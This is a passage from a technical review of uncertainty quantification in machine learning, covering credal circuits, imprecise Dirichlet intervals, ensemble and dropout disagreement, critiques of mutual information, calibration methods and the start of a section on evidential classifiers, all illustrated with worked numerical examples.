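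A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions that the forecaster regards as possible. Convex means that the set contains every blend of its members. For the untested coin it contains every q from 0 to 1, so r also ranges from 0 to 1. Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, argue that sets express ignorance better than distributions do, because a distribution always adds assumptions beyond dividing models into plausible and implausible ones. However, a set doesn't rank its members, so a forecaster who thinks a coin is probably fair but can't rule out 0.9 has to include 0.5 and 0.9 on equal terms.

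### Circuits with a range of weights

Mauá, Cozman and colleagues (2017), in *Credal Sum-Product Networks*, gave each sum node a set of weights instead of a single list, and Mauá, Conaty and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying sum-product networks*, continued the work. Any choice of weights, one from each node's set, produces an ordinary circuit, and the credal circuit represents all of these circuits together. The simplest way to build the sets is contamination, which mixes the fitted weights w with arbitrary weights v:

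(1 − ε) w + ε v

Take a sum node with weights 0.7 and 0.3 whose children have the values 0.2 and 0.6. Its ordinary value is 0.14 + 0.18 = 0.32. With 10 percent contamination, the first weight can lie anywhere between 0.63 and 0.73. The node's value is lowest when all the free weight goes to the smaller child, and highest when it goes to the larger one:

lower value = 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.308

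upper value = 0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.348

An algorithm repeats this step from the leaves to the root. All values and weights are nonnegative, so the lower value of a product is the product of its children's lower values, and a sum node reaches its lowest value when its children do. One pass therefore gives the lower probability of any observation, and a second pass gives the upper probability. If the weight sets have a more complicated shape, the algorithm has to solve a small linear program at each sum node.

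### Testing a class decision over the whole set

Suppose the node above is the root of a classifier, and 0.2 and 0.6 are the probabilities, in its two branches, of class A together with the observed input. For class B, the two values are 0.35 and 0.1, which average to 0.275. Class A wins with probability 0.32 / 0.595 = 0.54. To test this decision, the program checks that A beats B for every allowed choice of weights w:

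min over w of [S_w(A, e) − S_w(B, e)] > 0

where e is the observed input and S_w the value of the circuit. The difference between A and B is −0.15 in the first branch, 0.5 in the second and 0.045 on average. With contamination ε, the minimum is 0.045(1 − ε) − 0.15ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.23. The decision therefore tolerates contamination of up to 23 percent, and this largest tolerated value is its robustness.

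A different input might give A the value 0.32 and B the value 0.275 in both branches. The probability of A would again be 0.54, but changing the weights could not reverse the decision. Robustness therefore adds information about whether the branches agree on the winner.

Checking whether the two classes' intervals overlap would be too strict a test. If B's values were 0.18 and 0.38, then at 50 percent contamination A would range from 0.26 to 0.46 and B from 0.21 to 0.31. The intervals overlap, but A has the higher value in each branch, so it wins whatever the weights are.

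Mauá and colleagues tested robustness on 700 images of handwritten digits, repeatedly splitting them at random into equal training and test sets. The circuit classified 99.31 percent correctly. They compared robustness with the usual alternative, the gap between the two highest class probabilities.

| Measure | Median, correct | Median, wrong | Maximum, correct | Maximum, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
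| Robustness | 0.0363 | 0.0029 | 0.1524 | 0.0199 |
| Gap between top two classes | 0.0909 | 0.0880 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |

A robustness threshold of 0.02 would have caught every error and still accepted more than half of the correct predictions, while the gap was almost useless for detecting errors. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because each test half contains only two or three errors at this accuracy, and the same few odd images may recur across splits. The gap was also an unusually weak baseline. It never exceeded one third, so the top class never had a probability above 0.67, even though the classifier was right 99 percent of the time.

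Results on other datasets support this finding. In *Robustness in sum-product networks with continuous and categorical data*, de Wit, de Campos and colleagues extended the measure to continuous variables and found that it separated easy from hard cases of online purchase fraud better than the top class probability did. In *Cascading Sum-Product Networks using Robustness*, Conaty, Martínez del Rincon and de Campos (2018) passed fragile predictions to a second circuit and tested this on 46 public datasets. Accuracy generally improved with a threshold of 0.01, and more so with a threshold learned from the training data. In some pairings, however, the second circuit was much more accurate than the first. On a soybean-disease dataset, for instance, the simplest first model had an accuracy of 20 percent and its successor 76 percent, so passing on almost any prediction would have helped. The gains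 from pairs of circuits with similar accuracy are more convincing.

### Which queries stay tractable

Lower and upper marginals take polynomial time to compute in any credal circuit. Conditional queries are harder because a conditional probability is a ratio, and its minimum may require a low numerator and a high denominator. If a sum node has several parents, minimizing the ratio may require a weight to be high for one parent and low for another, but the node has only one set of weights. Mauá and colleagues prove that conditional expectations are then NP-hard and the class test coNP-complete. Both take polynomial time for a single queried variable if each internal node has at most one parent, as in the trees that most learning algorithms build. By contrast, *CREPO* (2021) describes inference in credal Bayesian networks as hard even on simple graphs.

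Mattei, Antonucci and colleagues (2020), in *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams*, studied circuits compiled from logical rules. In one example, the rules permit ten of the sixteen possible patterns in a four-pixel image. The credal version gives the other six a probability of zero, however wide its sets of probabilities are. Marginals are again exact. Conditional probabilities of one variable, and tests of whether the most probable explanation is the same across the set, are exact when each node is reachable by only one path. Otherwise the answers are conservative, so an interval may be too wide but never too narrow, and a further algorithm checks whether a given answer is exact. Villanueva Llerena and Mauá (2020), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robustness Analysis of Maximum A Posteriori Inference*, developed efficient tests of most probable explanations for deterministic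 sum-product networks.

Another compromise is to compute a guaranteed bound instead of the exact worst case. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) compiles a credal network into a credal circuit. The same uncertain probability may then appear at several sum nodes, and the method lets each copy vary separately. This can only widen the range, so the result is a valid upper bound on the worst case, and computing it takes time linear in the size of the circuit.

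In their medical example, at most 10 percent of patients have a severe strain. These patients test positive with probability 0.5 and show symptoms with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The rule is to treat when test and symptoms agree. A severe case goes untreated with probability 0.5 whatever the symptom rate, so the probability that a patient has a severe strain and goes untreated is at most 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The relaxed calculation uses a symptom rate of 0.4 after a positive test and 0.8 after a negative one, which gives a bound of 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07. This bound can guarantee a hospital that the probability stays below 0.08, but not that it stays below 0.06, even though the rule meets both limits. In their experiments, Wijk and colleagues found that the relaxed bound was often close to the true worst case.

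### Widths chosen by hand and widths set by data

Contamination of 10 percent is the same for a node fitted to ten records as for one fitted to ten million. It measures how sensitive an answer is to the weights, but not how uncertain those weights are, so it has the same weakness as a fixed dropout rate. The amount of data can differ greatly between nodes because, as Mattei and colleagues point out, parameters deep in a circuit apply only when many earlier conditions hold. After ten even yes-or-no splits, each node has about ten of 10,000 records left.

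The imprecise Dirichlet model ties the width to the count. Instead of one prior, it uses every Dirichlet prior with a fixed total strength s, which acts like s imaginary observations. If an outcome occurred n times in N trials, its probability lies between

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s)

The lower end comes from priors that put all the imaginary observations on other outcomes, and the upper end from priors that put them all on this one. Fixing s is essential because a set that included arbitrarily strong priors would give 0 to 1 whatever the data. With s = 2, the interval for heads is 0 to 1 for the untested coin, 0.583 to 0.75 after 7 heads in 10 flips, and 0.699 to 0.701 after 700 heads in 1,000.

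The model is equivalent to contaminating the observed frequencies with ε = s / (N + s). With s = 2, ten percent contamination is therefore right for a node with 18 records, but it gives intervals that are too narrow for nodes with fewer records and too wide for nodes with more.

These intervals are easy to misread because they measure only how much the choice of prior still matters, not sampling error. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the interval runs from 0.699 to 0.701, but sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the true chance of heads could easily be 0.68. The effect of the prior shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

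Levray and Belle (2019), in *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks*, learn the sets from data, but the width of their intervals depends on missing information, not sample size. Their algorithm divides records into clusters, one for each branch of a sum node, and a record with missing values may belong to several. If 60 of 100 records clearly belong to the first branch, 30 to the second and 10 to either, the weights are 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4. A thousand times as many records in the same proportions would give the same intervals. Levray and Belle prove that if no values are missing, the algorithm returns an ordinary sum-product network with single weights, even from ten records.

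They report better likelihoods than an ordinary network trained on complete data for 13 of 16 datasets. But this result separately uses the most favourable weights in the set for each test record, and no single distribution could achieve it. On a set of Reuters news stories with values missing from 1 percent of records, the log-likelihood was −73.1 with those weights, −88.5 with average ones and −111.2 with the worst, compared with −86.0 for the ordinary network. Learning took about three hours instead of 25 minutes.

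Relative likelihood, the method of Löhr and colleagues, does follow sampling error. It compares each model h with the model that fits the training data best:

γ(h) = L(h) / L(best)

where L is the probability that a model gives to the training labels. The set keeps every model with γ of at least α. For a single probability, α = 0.15 roughly matches a 95 percent confidence interval.

| How the set is built | 7 heads in 10 | 700 heads in 1,000 |
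|---|---|---|
| 10 percent contamination | 0.630 to 0.730 | 0.630 to 0.730 |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0.583 to 0.750 | 0.699 to 0.701 |
| Relative likelihood, α = 0.15 | 0.395 to 0.915 | 0.671 to 0.728 |

The choice of α still matters. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, a fair coin gives 6 heads in 10 flips. The true probability of heads, 0.5, has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so a set with α = 0.9 excludes it.

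### Measuring uncertainty on a set

A set of probabilities has no average, so the entropy decomposition needs a replacement. Löhr and colleagues use one that Abellán, Klir and Moral proposed in 2006. The highest entropy in the set measures total uncertainty, the lowest measures the aleatory part, and the difference measures the epistemic part.

For 7 heads in 10 flips, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives a maximum entropy of 0.98 bits, at a heads probability of 0.583, and a minimum of 0.81 bits, at 0.75. The difference, 0.17 bits, is the epistemic uncertainty. With 700 heads in 1,000 flips, it falls to 0.002 bits. The untested coin has a total uncertainty of 1 bit, all of it epistemic, whereas the flat beta distribution gave it only 0.28 bits of mutual information. Complete ignorance therefore gets the highest possible score, as critics of mutual information want.

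However, the aleatory part of the untested coin is zero even though the coin may well be fair, because the lowest entropy is only a lower bound on the noise. The epistemic part also depends on where the set lies. It is 0.03 bits for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.72 bits for the equally wide interval from 0.8 to 1. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) proposes measures based on distances instead of entropy and tests them by letting image classifiers abstain.

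### Neural networks that predict sets

No program can list every network whose relative likelihood exceeds α, so Löhr and colleagues approximate the set with a small group of networks. They stop training each one at a different relative likelihood between α and 1. They also add a large constant to a different class score in each network, so that each starts by assigning almost all its probability to a different class. The set therefore covers all possible predictions before training and shrinks as the networks learn. With ordinary starting weights, all the networks would begin with nearly equal class probabilities, and the set would be smallest before training.

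For each input, the lowest and highest probabilities that the networks assign to each class define the set. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the set larger than necessary. If two networks predict (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) for three classes, the intervals also include (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is not a weighted average of the two predictions.

They judged the sets by coverage, the share of test inputs whose true class distribution lies inside the set, and by how narrow the intervals are. The true distributions came from repeated human labelling, with 100 annotators for each item in a dataset of sentence pairs. Lowering α raised coverage and widened the intervals, as intended. But wider sets were worse at detecting unfamiliar images, because poorly fitting networks also disagree about familiar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images of house numbers,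 the AUROC of the epistemic measure was 0.948 at α = 1, 0.862 at 0.6 and 0.582 at 0.2.

The best detector is thus the one whose set should, in theory, be smallest. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes how the sets shrink from all possible predictions, as α approaches 0, to only the best-fitting prediction at α = 1. In practice, training at α = 1 still produces several different networks, and their disagreement is the signal used for detection. Training several networks takes a lot of computation, and *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) presents a method intended to reduce it while keeping the likelihood interpretation.

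### A separate output for ambiguity

All these methods derive both kinds of uncertainty from one set, but Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) learn the two signals separately in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the label from those concepts. In their version, CREDENCE, five small networks share a fixed text encoder, and each predicts every concept. The lowest and highest predictions form an interval for each concept, and the variance of the five predictions is the epistemic signal. A separate output, trained on disagreement between human annotators, gives the aleatory signal.

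On restaurant reviews, the epistemic signal correlated with the model's errors at 0.287, and the aleatory signal correlated with the share of annotators who marked a concept "unknown" at 0.785. Without the separate output, the aleatory correlation fell to 0.356, while the epistemic correlation barely changed, at 0.285. A version that learned ambiguity without annotators' disagreement had an aleatory correlation of 0.523.

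The result shows that a network can learn to predict where annotators will be unsure. It is weaker evidence for credal sets themselves, because the classification uses the average prediction and the epistemic signal is an ordinary variance. The rival methods were also not trained on annotator disagreement, so much of CREDENCE's advantage comes from extra labels. An annotator may also mark a restaurant's noise level as unknown because the review never mentions it. That uncertainty is aleatory for a model that sees only the review, but asking the diner would resolve it.

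Mukherjee and colleagues split the reviews at the median of each signal and suggest a response for each group.

| Epistemic signal | Aleatory signal | Suggested response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Automate | 78.8 percent |
| High | Low | Collect more data | 56.6 percent |
| Low | High | Human review | 85.7 percent |
| High | High | Abstain | 65.3 percent |

The model was more accurate on the reviews it would send to a person than on those it would automate. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that people may legitimately disagree about an ambiguous review even if the model matches the recorded label. They also report that correcting the five most ambiguous concepts raised accuracy by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 for the five with the highest epistemic signal. But the dataset has only four concepts, so it is unclear how the two selections could differ.

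### Are the intervals too wide to use?

Interval width can build up quickly. If ten independent nodes each have bounds of 0.308 and 0.348, the upper bound of their product is more than three times the lower bound. With intervals this wide, a user who asked for a diagnosis may receive a list of possible diseases instead of a single one.

One reply is that a wide interval matters only if it changes the decision, and often it doesn't. De Campos (2018), in *(Some) Machine Learning with (some) Imprecise Probabilities*, describes an experiment on 4,500 photographs of textures in 24 classes. A simple credal classifier, based on the imprecise Dirichlet model, returned a single class for 95 percent of the images and was right on 94 percent of those. On the other 5 percent, the most probable class depended on the prior. The ordinary version of the classifier was right on 56 percent of these images,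 while the credal version returned 2.4 classes on average and included the correct one in 85 percent of cases. A cutoff on class probability would have missed many of these images, because the ordinary classifier gave its chosen class a probability above 90 percent on half of them.

If the user needs a single answer, de Campos suggests passing the case to another credal classifier until one is certain. Another option is to choose the action whose worst expected result is best. Suppose a bet on heads costs 0.5 and pays 1. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the relative-likelihood interval for the probability of heads starts at 0.395, so the worst expected result is a loss of 0.105 and the user should decline the bet. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, the worst expected result is a gain of 0.171, so the user should accept.

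This rule always gives an answer, but it can be extremely cautious. For the untested coin, a forecaster following it would decline a bet that cost 0.01 and paid 1. A forecaster with a flat prior would accept that bet, as most people would.

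## Disagreement among sampled or ensembled networks

Unlike a credal set, which does not rank its members, a Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every possible setting of its weights. Settings that fit the training data better get higher probabilities.

### A posterior over weights

The method starts from a prior p(w) over the weights w and updates it with Bayes' rule:

p(w | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) / p(data)

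Each setting of the weights w defines a complete network with its own softmax output. The forecast for an input is the average of these outputs under the posterior. The entropy decomposition applies to these outputs as it did to the two models at 0.9 and 0.1.

Suppose the corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Its weight never affects a prediction on those images, so the weight's posterior stays equal to its prior. If the data determine the other weights well, all plausible networks give nearly the same output for a new image with a black corner. That output may still be 50:50, for example if the digit is smudged, and this uncertainty is aleatory. On an image with a bright corner, the plausible networks disagree because the corner pixel's weight is positive in some and negative in others, which makes the uncertainty epistemic.

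Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator, p(data), is an average of p(data | w) over all possible weights. A grid with ten values for each of 100 weights would have 10¹⁰⁰ points, and image networks often have millions of weights. Algebra gives the average exactly for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Researchers therefore use approximations. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) studies the two most common, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

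### Ensembles and dropout as stand-ins

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually five to ten, trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The user treats each network as one draw from the posterior. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which the user runs perhaps 30 times with different units switched off each time.

Neither sampling nor ensembling is guaranteed to produce the right amount of disagreement. In the corner-pixel example, the pixel is zero in every training image. The training signal for its weight is the prediction error times the pixel's value, so the weight keeps its random starting value. If the starting values have standard deviation α and the new image's corner has brightness c, the networks' scores for that image have variance α²c². Doubling α would quadruple the variance with the same data. Weight decay, a common setting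 that shrinks all weights during training, would gradually remove the disagreement. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives a general version of the variance formula for models that fit their training data exactly, and simulations matched it with a median error of 1.9 percent.

Heiss and colleagues note that some researchers train every network on the full dataset, while others give each network a different random resample, which increases disagreement. *Position* (2025) argues that many methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they capture only the randomness of the training procedure and not the randomness in which data were collected. Resampling is one way to include the randomness in the data.

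Ensembles tend to work better than dropout despite these problems. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 combinations of methods on lung scans, MRI scans and photographs of the eye. Ensembles of five networks ranked best overall and were much better than the other methods at detecting altered images or images from unfamiliar cameras. One likely reason is that separate training runs can reach quite different solutions, while dropout only varies a single one.

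### From softmax outputs to two numbers

The calculation is the same for ensembles and dropout. Each network or dropout pattern produces one softmax output, and the mutual information is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs.

Suppose three networks classify eye scans as healthy, mild or severe. One scan lies on the border between healthy and mild disease, and the other comes from an unfamiliar type of camera.

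| | Ambiguous scan | Entropy (bits) | Unfamiliar scan | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.361 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.569 |
| Network 2 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.369 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 1.522 |
| Network 3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.361 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.569 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.369 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1.369 |

The averaged predictions are identical, so the total uncertainty is 1.369 bits for both scans. The average entropy is 1.364 bits for the ambiguous scan, which leaves 0.005 bits of mutual information, and 0.887 bits for the unfamiliar one, which leaves 0.482.

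Small ensembles understate epistemic uncertainty even if the networks are exact draws from the posterior. The networks' predictions lie closer to their own average than to the posterior mean, so the measured variance for M networks is on average (M − 1)/M of the true variance, or 80% with five networks.

### Which properties should the measure have?

The most prominent critique of these measures comes from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that mutual information measures conflict between models, not ignorance. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have:

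| Property | Does mutual information have it? |
|---|---|
| It is never negative | Yes |
| It is zero if only one probability is plausible | Yes |
| It is highest for a uniform belief | No |
| It rises if belief spreads out around the same mean | Yes, although Wimmer and colleagues say no |
| It stays the same if belief shifts without changing its spread | No |

As the coin examples showed, a uniform belief has less mutual information than an even split between "always heads" and "always tails". Wimmer and colleagues think the order should be reversed, because someone who has narrowed the possibilities to two knows more than someone who knows nothing.

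Mutual information also changes when a belief shifts but keeps its width. It is 0.039 bits for a flat belief between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.068 bits for a flat belief between 0.6 and 1.

Mutual information rises when belief spreads out around the same mean. Spreading belief this way replaces each plausible value of q with a gamble between a higher and a lower value whose average is q, so the mean prediction and the total entropy stay the same. Because entropy is concave, the average entropy of the two new values is below the entropy of q. The aleatory part therefore falls, and mutual information rises. Wimmer and colleagues' proposed counterexample compares beliefs with means of 0.7 and 0.5, so it doesn't test this property.

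The same construction shows that two requirements in the list conflict. Replacing each q in the uniform belief with a gamble that gives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise produces an even split between "always heads" and "always tails", with the mean still at 0.5. If spreading a belief must always raise the measure, this split must score higher than the uniform belief, so no measure can also give the uniform belief the highest score. A weaker version of the list requires only that spreading not lower the measure, but then the split and the uniform belief must tie. Mutual information is higher for the split because a single flip would show whether the coin always lands heads or always lands tails.

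Two other objections are harder to answer. The first concerns the assumption that epistemic and aleatory uncertainty add up to total uncertainty. A learner who knows nothing should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both use the same scale, the aleatory part must be zero, even for a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on aleatory uncertainty.

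The second objection is that the aleatory estimate depends on how much the model has learned. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1 and 100 percent of two image datasets. They repeated this with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around one trained setting of the weights. The noise in the images stayed the same, but in three of the four cases the aleatory estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. In those cases, the estimates from small training sets overstated the noise.

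### Measures derived from a loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that uncertainty measures follow from two earlier choices, the model and the loss used to score its predictions, so researchers shouldn't design the measures from lists of properties. On this view, asking for a certain property amounts to restricting the choice of model or loss.

The loss should be strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes expected loss only by reporting the true probabilities. Every such loss defines an entropy, which is the expected loss of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the networks' predictions plus their average divergence from the averaged prediction.

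The logarithmic loss gives ordinary entropy and mutual information. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors of the class probabilities, gives 1 − Σpₖ² as its entropy and the sum of the class variances as its epistemic part. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) adds the zero-one loss, which simply counts wrong answers. It is proper but not strictly so, because it depends only on which class comes first. Its total is 1 minus the highest averaged probability. The two eye scans give:

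| Loss | Total, both scans | Epistemic, ambiguous scan | Epistemic, unfamiliar scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, in bits | 1.369 | 0.005 | 0.482 |
| Brier | 0.585 | 0.003 | 0.248 |
| Zero-one | 0.550 | 0.033 | 0.283 |

All three measures identify the unfamiliar scan, but the epistemic share of its uncertainty is 35, 42 or 52 percent depending on the loss. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* recommends matching the measure to the task. If all misdiagnoses are equally serious, the zero-one figure is how much knowing which network was right would reduce the chance of error, here 28 percentage points.

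The Brier version doesn't change when a belief shifts without changing its spread, because variance depends only on spread. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) develops measures of this kind for each class separately. But no strictly proper loss can give the uniform belief the highest score, since the argument about gambles applies to all such losses.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that the usual measure treats the averaged prediction as if it came from the true model, although the average may match no plausible model. Schweighofer (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, classifies alternative measures by which model makes the prediction and what is used in place of the true model. If each network takes both roles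 in turn, the epistemic part is the average divergence between pairs of networks. This is 0.011 bits for the ambiguous scan and 1.22 bits for the unfamiliar one. In his experiments, the best measure depended on the task, and epistemic measures had limitations on out-of-distribution data.

Alamri and colleagues also include a third term, grounding, which is the divergence between the averaged prediction and the true probabilities. If all three networks give a severely diseased eye a 98 percent chance of being healthy, entropy and disagreement are both close to zero, and nearly all the error is in the grounding term. Computing this term requires the true probabilities, which an ensemble cannot provide.

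### Why disagreement can vanish in large networks

Fellaji and Pennerath found that disagreement decreased as networks grew, even though larger networks can fit the same data in more ways and so should disagree more. They trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks, and dropout networks sampled 30 times, while varying the number of units and the number of training images.

On handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the training set grew, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with few training images, where it should have been highest. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. An ensemble of ten ResNet-18 networks behaved similarly. Below about a thousand training images, its mutual information rose as the training set grew, and it hardly differed between right and wrong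 predictions.

Larger networks were also more accurate on the same training set, so some of the fall might reflect real knowledge. But that can't explain the results on unfamiliar images. CIFAR-10 networks inside the hole had lower mutual information on house numbers than on familiar photographs, and the AUROC fell below 0.5. Fellaji and Pennerath couldn't explain why it was also below 0.5 for small networks with many training images. Large networks trained on large datasets detected the house numbers well, so size alone does not make detection fail.

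One possible explanation for low mutual information among large networks is that each one already acts as an ensemble internally. Suppose small networks predict 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The mutual information across many of them is 0.53 bits. If each large network averages 100 independent small ones, the large networks all predict close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and their mutual information is about 0.005 bits. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but 0.995 bits of it now count as aleatory because averaging hides the disagreement among the small networks.

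It is uncertain whether real networks do this, and averaging can't be the whole explanation. If averaging reduced every score by the same factor, the order of the inputs would not change, so the AUROC would not change either.

Young proves that disagreement can also vanish because training works perfectly. Suppose several networks each learn from millions of simulated coins to predict a coin's next flip from its earlier flips. For a coin with no earlier flips, the best prediction is 0.5. Every well-trained network gives this prediction, so the networks agree completely, although the true mutual information is 0.28 bits. The result applies to models trained across many datasets to make predictions from the examples in their input. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of the mutual information fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed constant.

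Christensen and colleagues also report a collapse of epistemic uncertainty in medical imaging. Their sampled networks mostly produced the same average prediction, so the epistemic maps were much fainter than the aleatory ones. The study shows that the collapse occurs in practical models, but it can't show whether size causes it because all the networks had about 16 million parameters.

Weights can also remain uncertain when predictions agree. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ equivalent arrangements. For this reason, *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) questions whether variation in predictions fully captures epistemic uncertainty. However, the arrangement does not matter to a user who needs only predictions.

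### Calibrating the two parts separately

If an ensemble disagrees too little, temperature scaling can't fix it, because it has only one constant to adjust. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses two constants. If fₘ is the vector of scores from network m and f̄ is the average over the networks, the adjusted scores are

((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ) / c₁

Setting c₁ below 1 makes every network more confident, and setting c₂ above 1 moves the networks' scores further apart. The program converts the adjusted scores to probabilities and averages them. It tries a grid of values for c₁ and c₂ and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

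Take two networks, two classes and a familiar input on which the score differences are 1.9 and 2.1. On an unfamiliar input they are 1 and 3. With c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3, the averaged probability of the first class changes as follows:

| Input | Score differences before | After | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.9 and 2.1 | 2.1 and 2.9 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar | 1 and 3 | −1.3 and 6.3 | 0.84 | 0.61 |

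The ensemble becomes more confident on the familiar input and much less confident on the unfamiliar one.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on six text-classification tasks, each with a full training set and a 10 percent subset. The ensembles contained 5 or 50 fine-tuned language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. JUCAL reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15 percent relative to the best existing calibration methods. It also reduced the size of prediction sets, the lists of classes meant to include the right one with high confidence (usually 99 percent), by up to 20 percent. On most datasets, five models with JUCAL beat 50 models with temperature scaling. Fitting JUCAL's constants took a few minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas training the models had taken 3,800 hours on graphics processors.

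The adjusted estimates also changed with more training data roughly as theory predicts. With the full training sets, the epistemic part was lower on all six tasks for ensembles of 50 and on five of the six for ensembles of 5. The aleatory part did not consistently fall.

This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the fitting procedure scores only the averaged prediction, not each part separately. JUCAL also can't repair a complete collapse, in which all the networks give the same scores, because there is then no disagreement for c₂ to enlarge.

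### Which classes the networks disagree about

A single epistemic score doesn't show whether the networks are confusing two harmless classes or missing a dangerous one. *Not Just How Much, But Where* therefore gives each class k its own score:

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2 × mean of pₖ)

These are the terms of the variance approximation to mutual information introduced earlier. They separate by class because the second-order expansion of entropy has no cross terms between classes. For the unfamiliar eye scan, the healthy and mild classes each contribute 0.195 bits, and the severe class contributes 0.036 bits. The sum is 0.426 bits, while the exact mutual information is 0.482 bits.

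Dividing the variance by the mean makes disagreement about rare classes easier to see. The variance of a probability can't exceed its mean times 1 minus its mean, so a class with a mean of 0.01 has a variance below 0.01 however much the networks disagree. In the eye scan, the variance for "healthy" is 24 times that for "severe", but its Cₖ is only 5 times as large. The division also makes the score change when a belief shifts, which is one of the faults Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information. The paper defends this as a drawback worth accepting in order to compare rare classes with common ones.

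The approximation becomes unreliable when the networks' predictions for a rare class are very skewed, so the method includes a skewness check. But the check misses errors from symmetric disagreement. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same class, the skewness is zero, but the approximation gives 0.46 bits instead of 0.53.

The main test used 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded from 0 to 3 for diabetic eye disease. Grades 2 and 3 need treatment. A Bayesian network sampled 30 times could refer its most uncertain cases to a doctor. The score was the share of the remaining grade 2 and 3 cases that the network classified as not needing treatment.

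| Score used for referral | Missed with 20 percent referred | Area under the miss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Cₖ of grades 2 and 3 | 30.2 percent | 0.285 |
| Mutual information | 33.9 percent | 0.436 |
| Predictive entropy | 40.1 percent | 0.604 |
| Summed variance of grades 2 and 3 | 40.9 percent | 0.650 |

The last column covers all referral rates, and lower values are better. The gain over the summed variance supports dividing by the mean, since both scores use only the treatable grades. However, the ten scores compared did not include the averaged probability of a treatable grade, so it is unclear how much of the benefit requires measuring disagreement.

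The advantage also depended on the sampling method. With Monte Carlo dropout, the areas were almost equal, at 0.419 for the larger Cₖ and 0.425 for mutual information. A different score from the same paper did much better, with an area of 0.197. This score is high only when a safe and a treatable grade both have high Cₖ and their probabilities move in opposite directions from sample to sample.

Summing Cₖ over all classes only slightly improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC rose from 0.724 to 0.735 for networks trained on clothing and tested on Japanese characters, and from 0.802 to 0.815 for networks trained on intensive-care records and tested on newborns. With an ensemble on the intensive-care records, the AUROCs were 0.752 and 0.753. The sum also becomes less accurate with many classes, because more of them have probabilities near zero. On a dataset with 100 classes, it exceeded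 the mutual information by 17 percent for a Bayesian network and by 89 percent for dropout.

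## Networks that output a Dirichlet distribution

An evidential classifier outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities, rather than a single set of probabilities. It needs only one network and one pass per prediction, unlike a deep ensemble. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the best-known version in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*.

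### Evidence for each class

Sensoy and colleagues replace the softmax with ReLU units, so the last layer gives one nonnegative number per class, which they call evidence. Adding one to the evidence eₖ for class k gives the Dirichlet parameter αₖ. With K classes, and S for the sum of the parameters,

pₖ = αₖ / S

uncertainty = K / S

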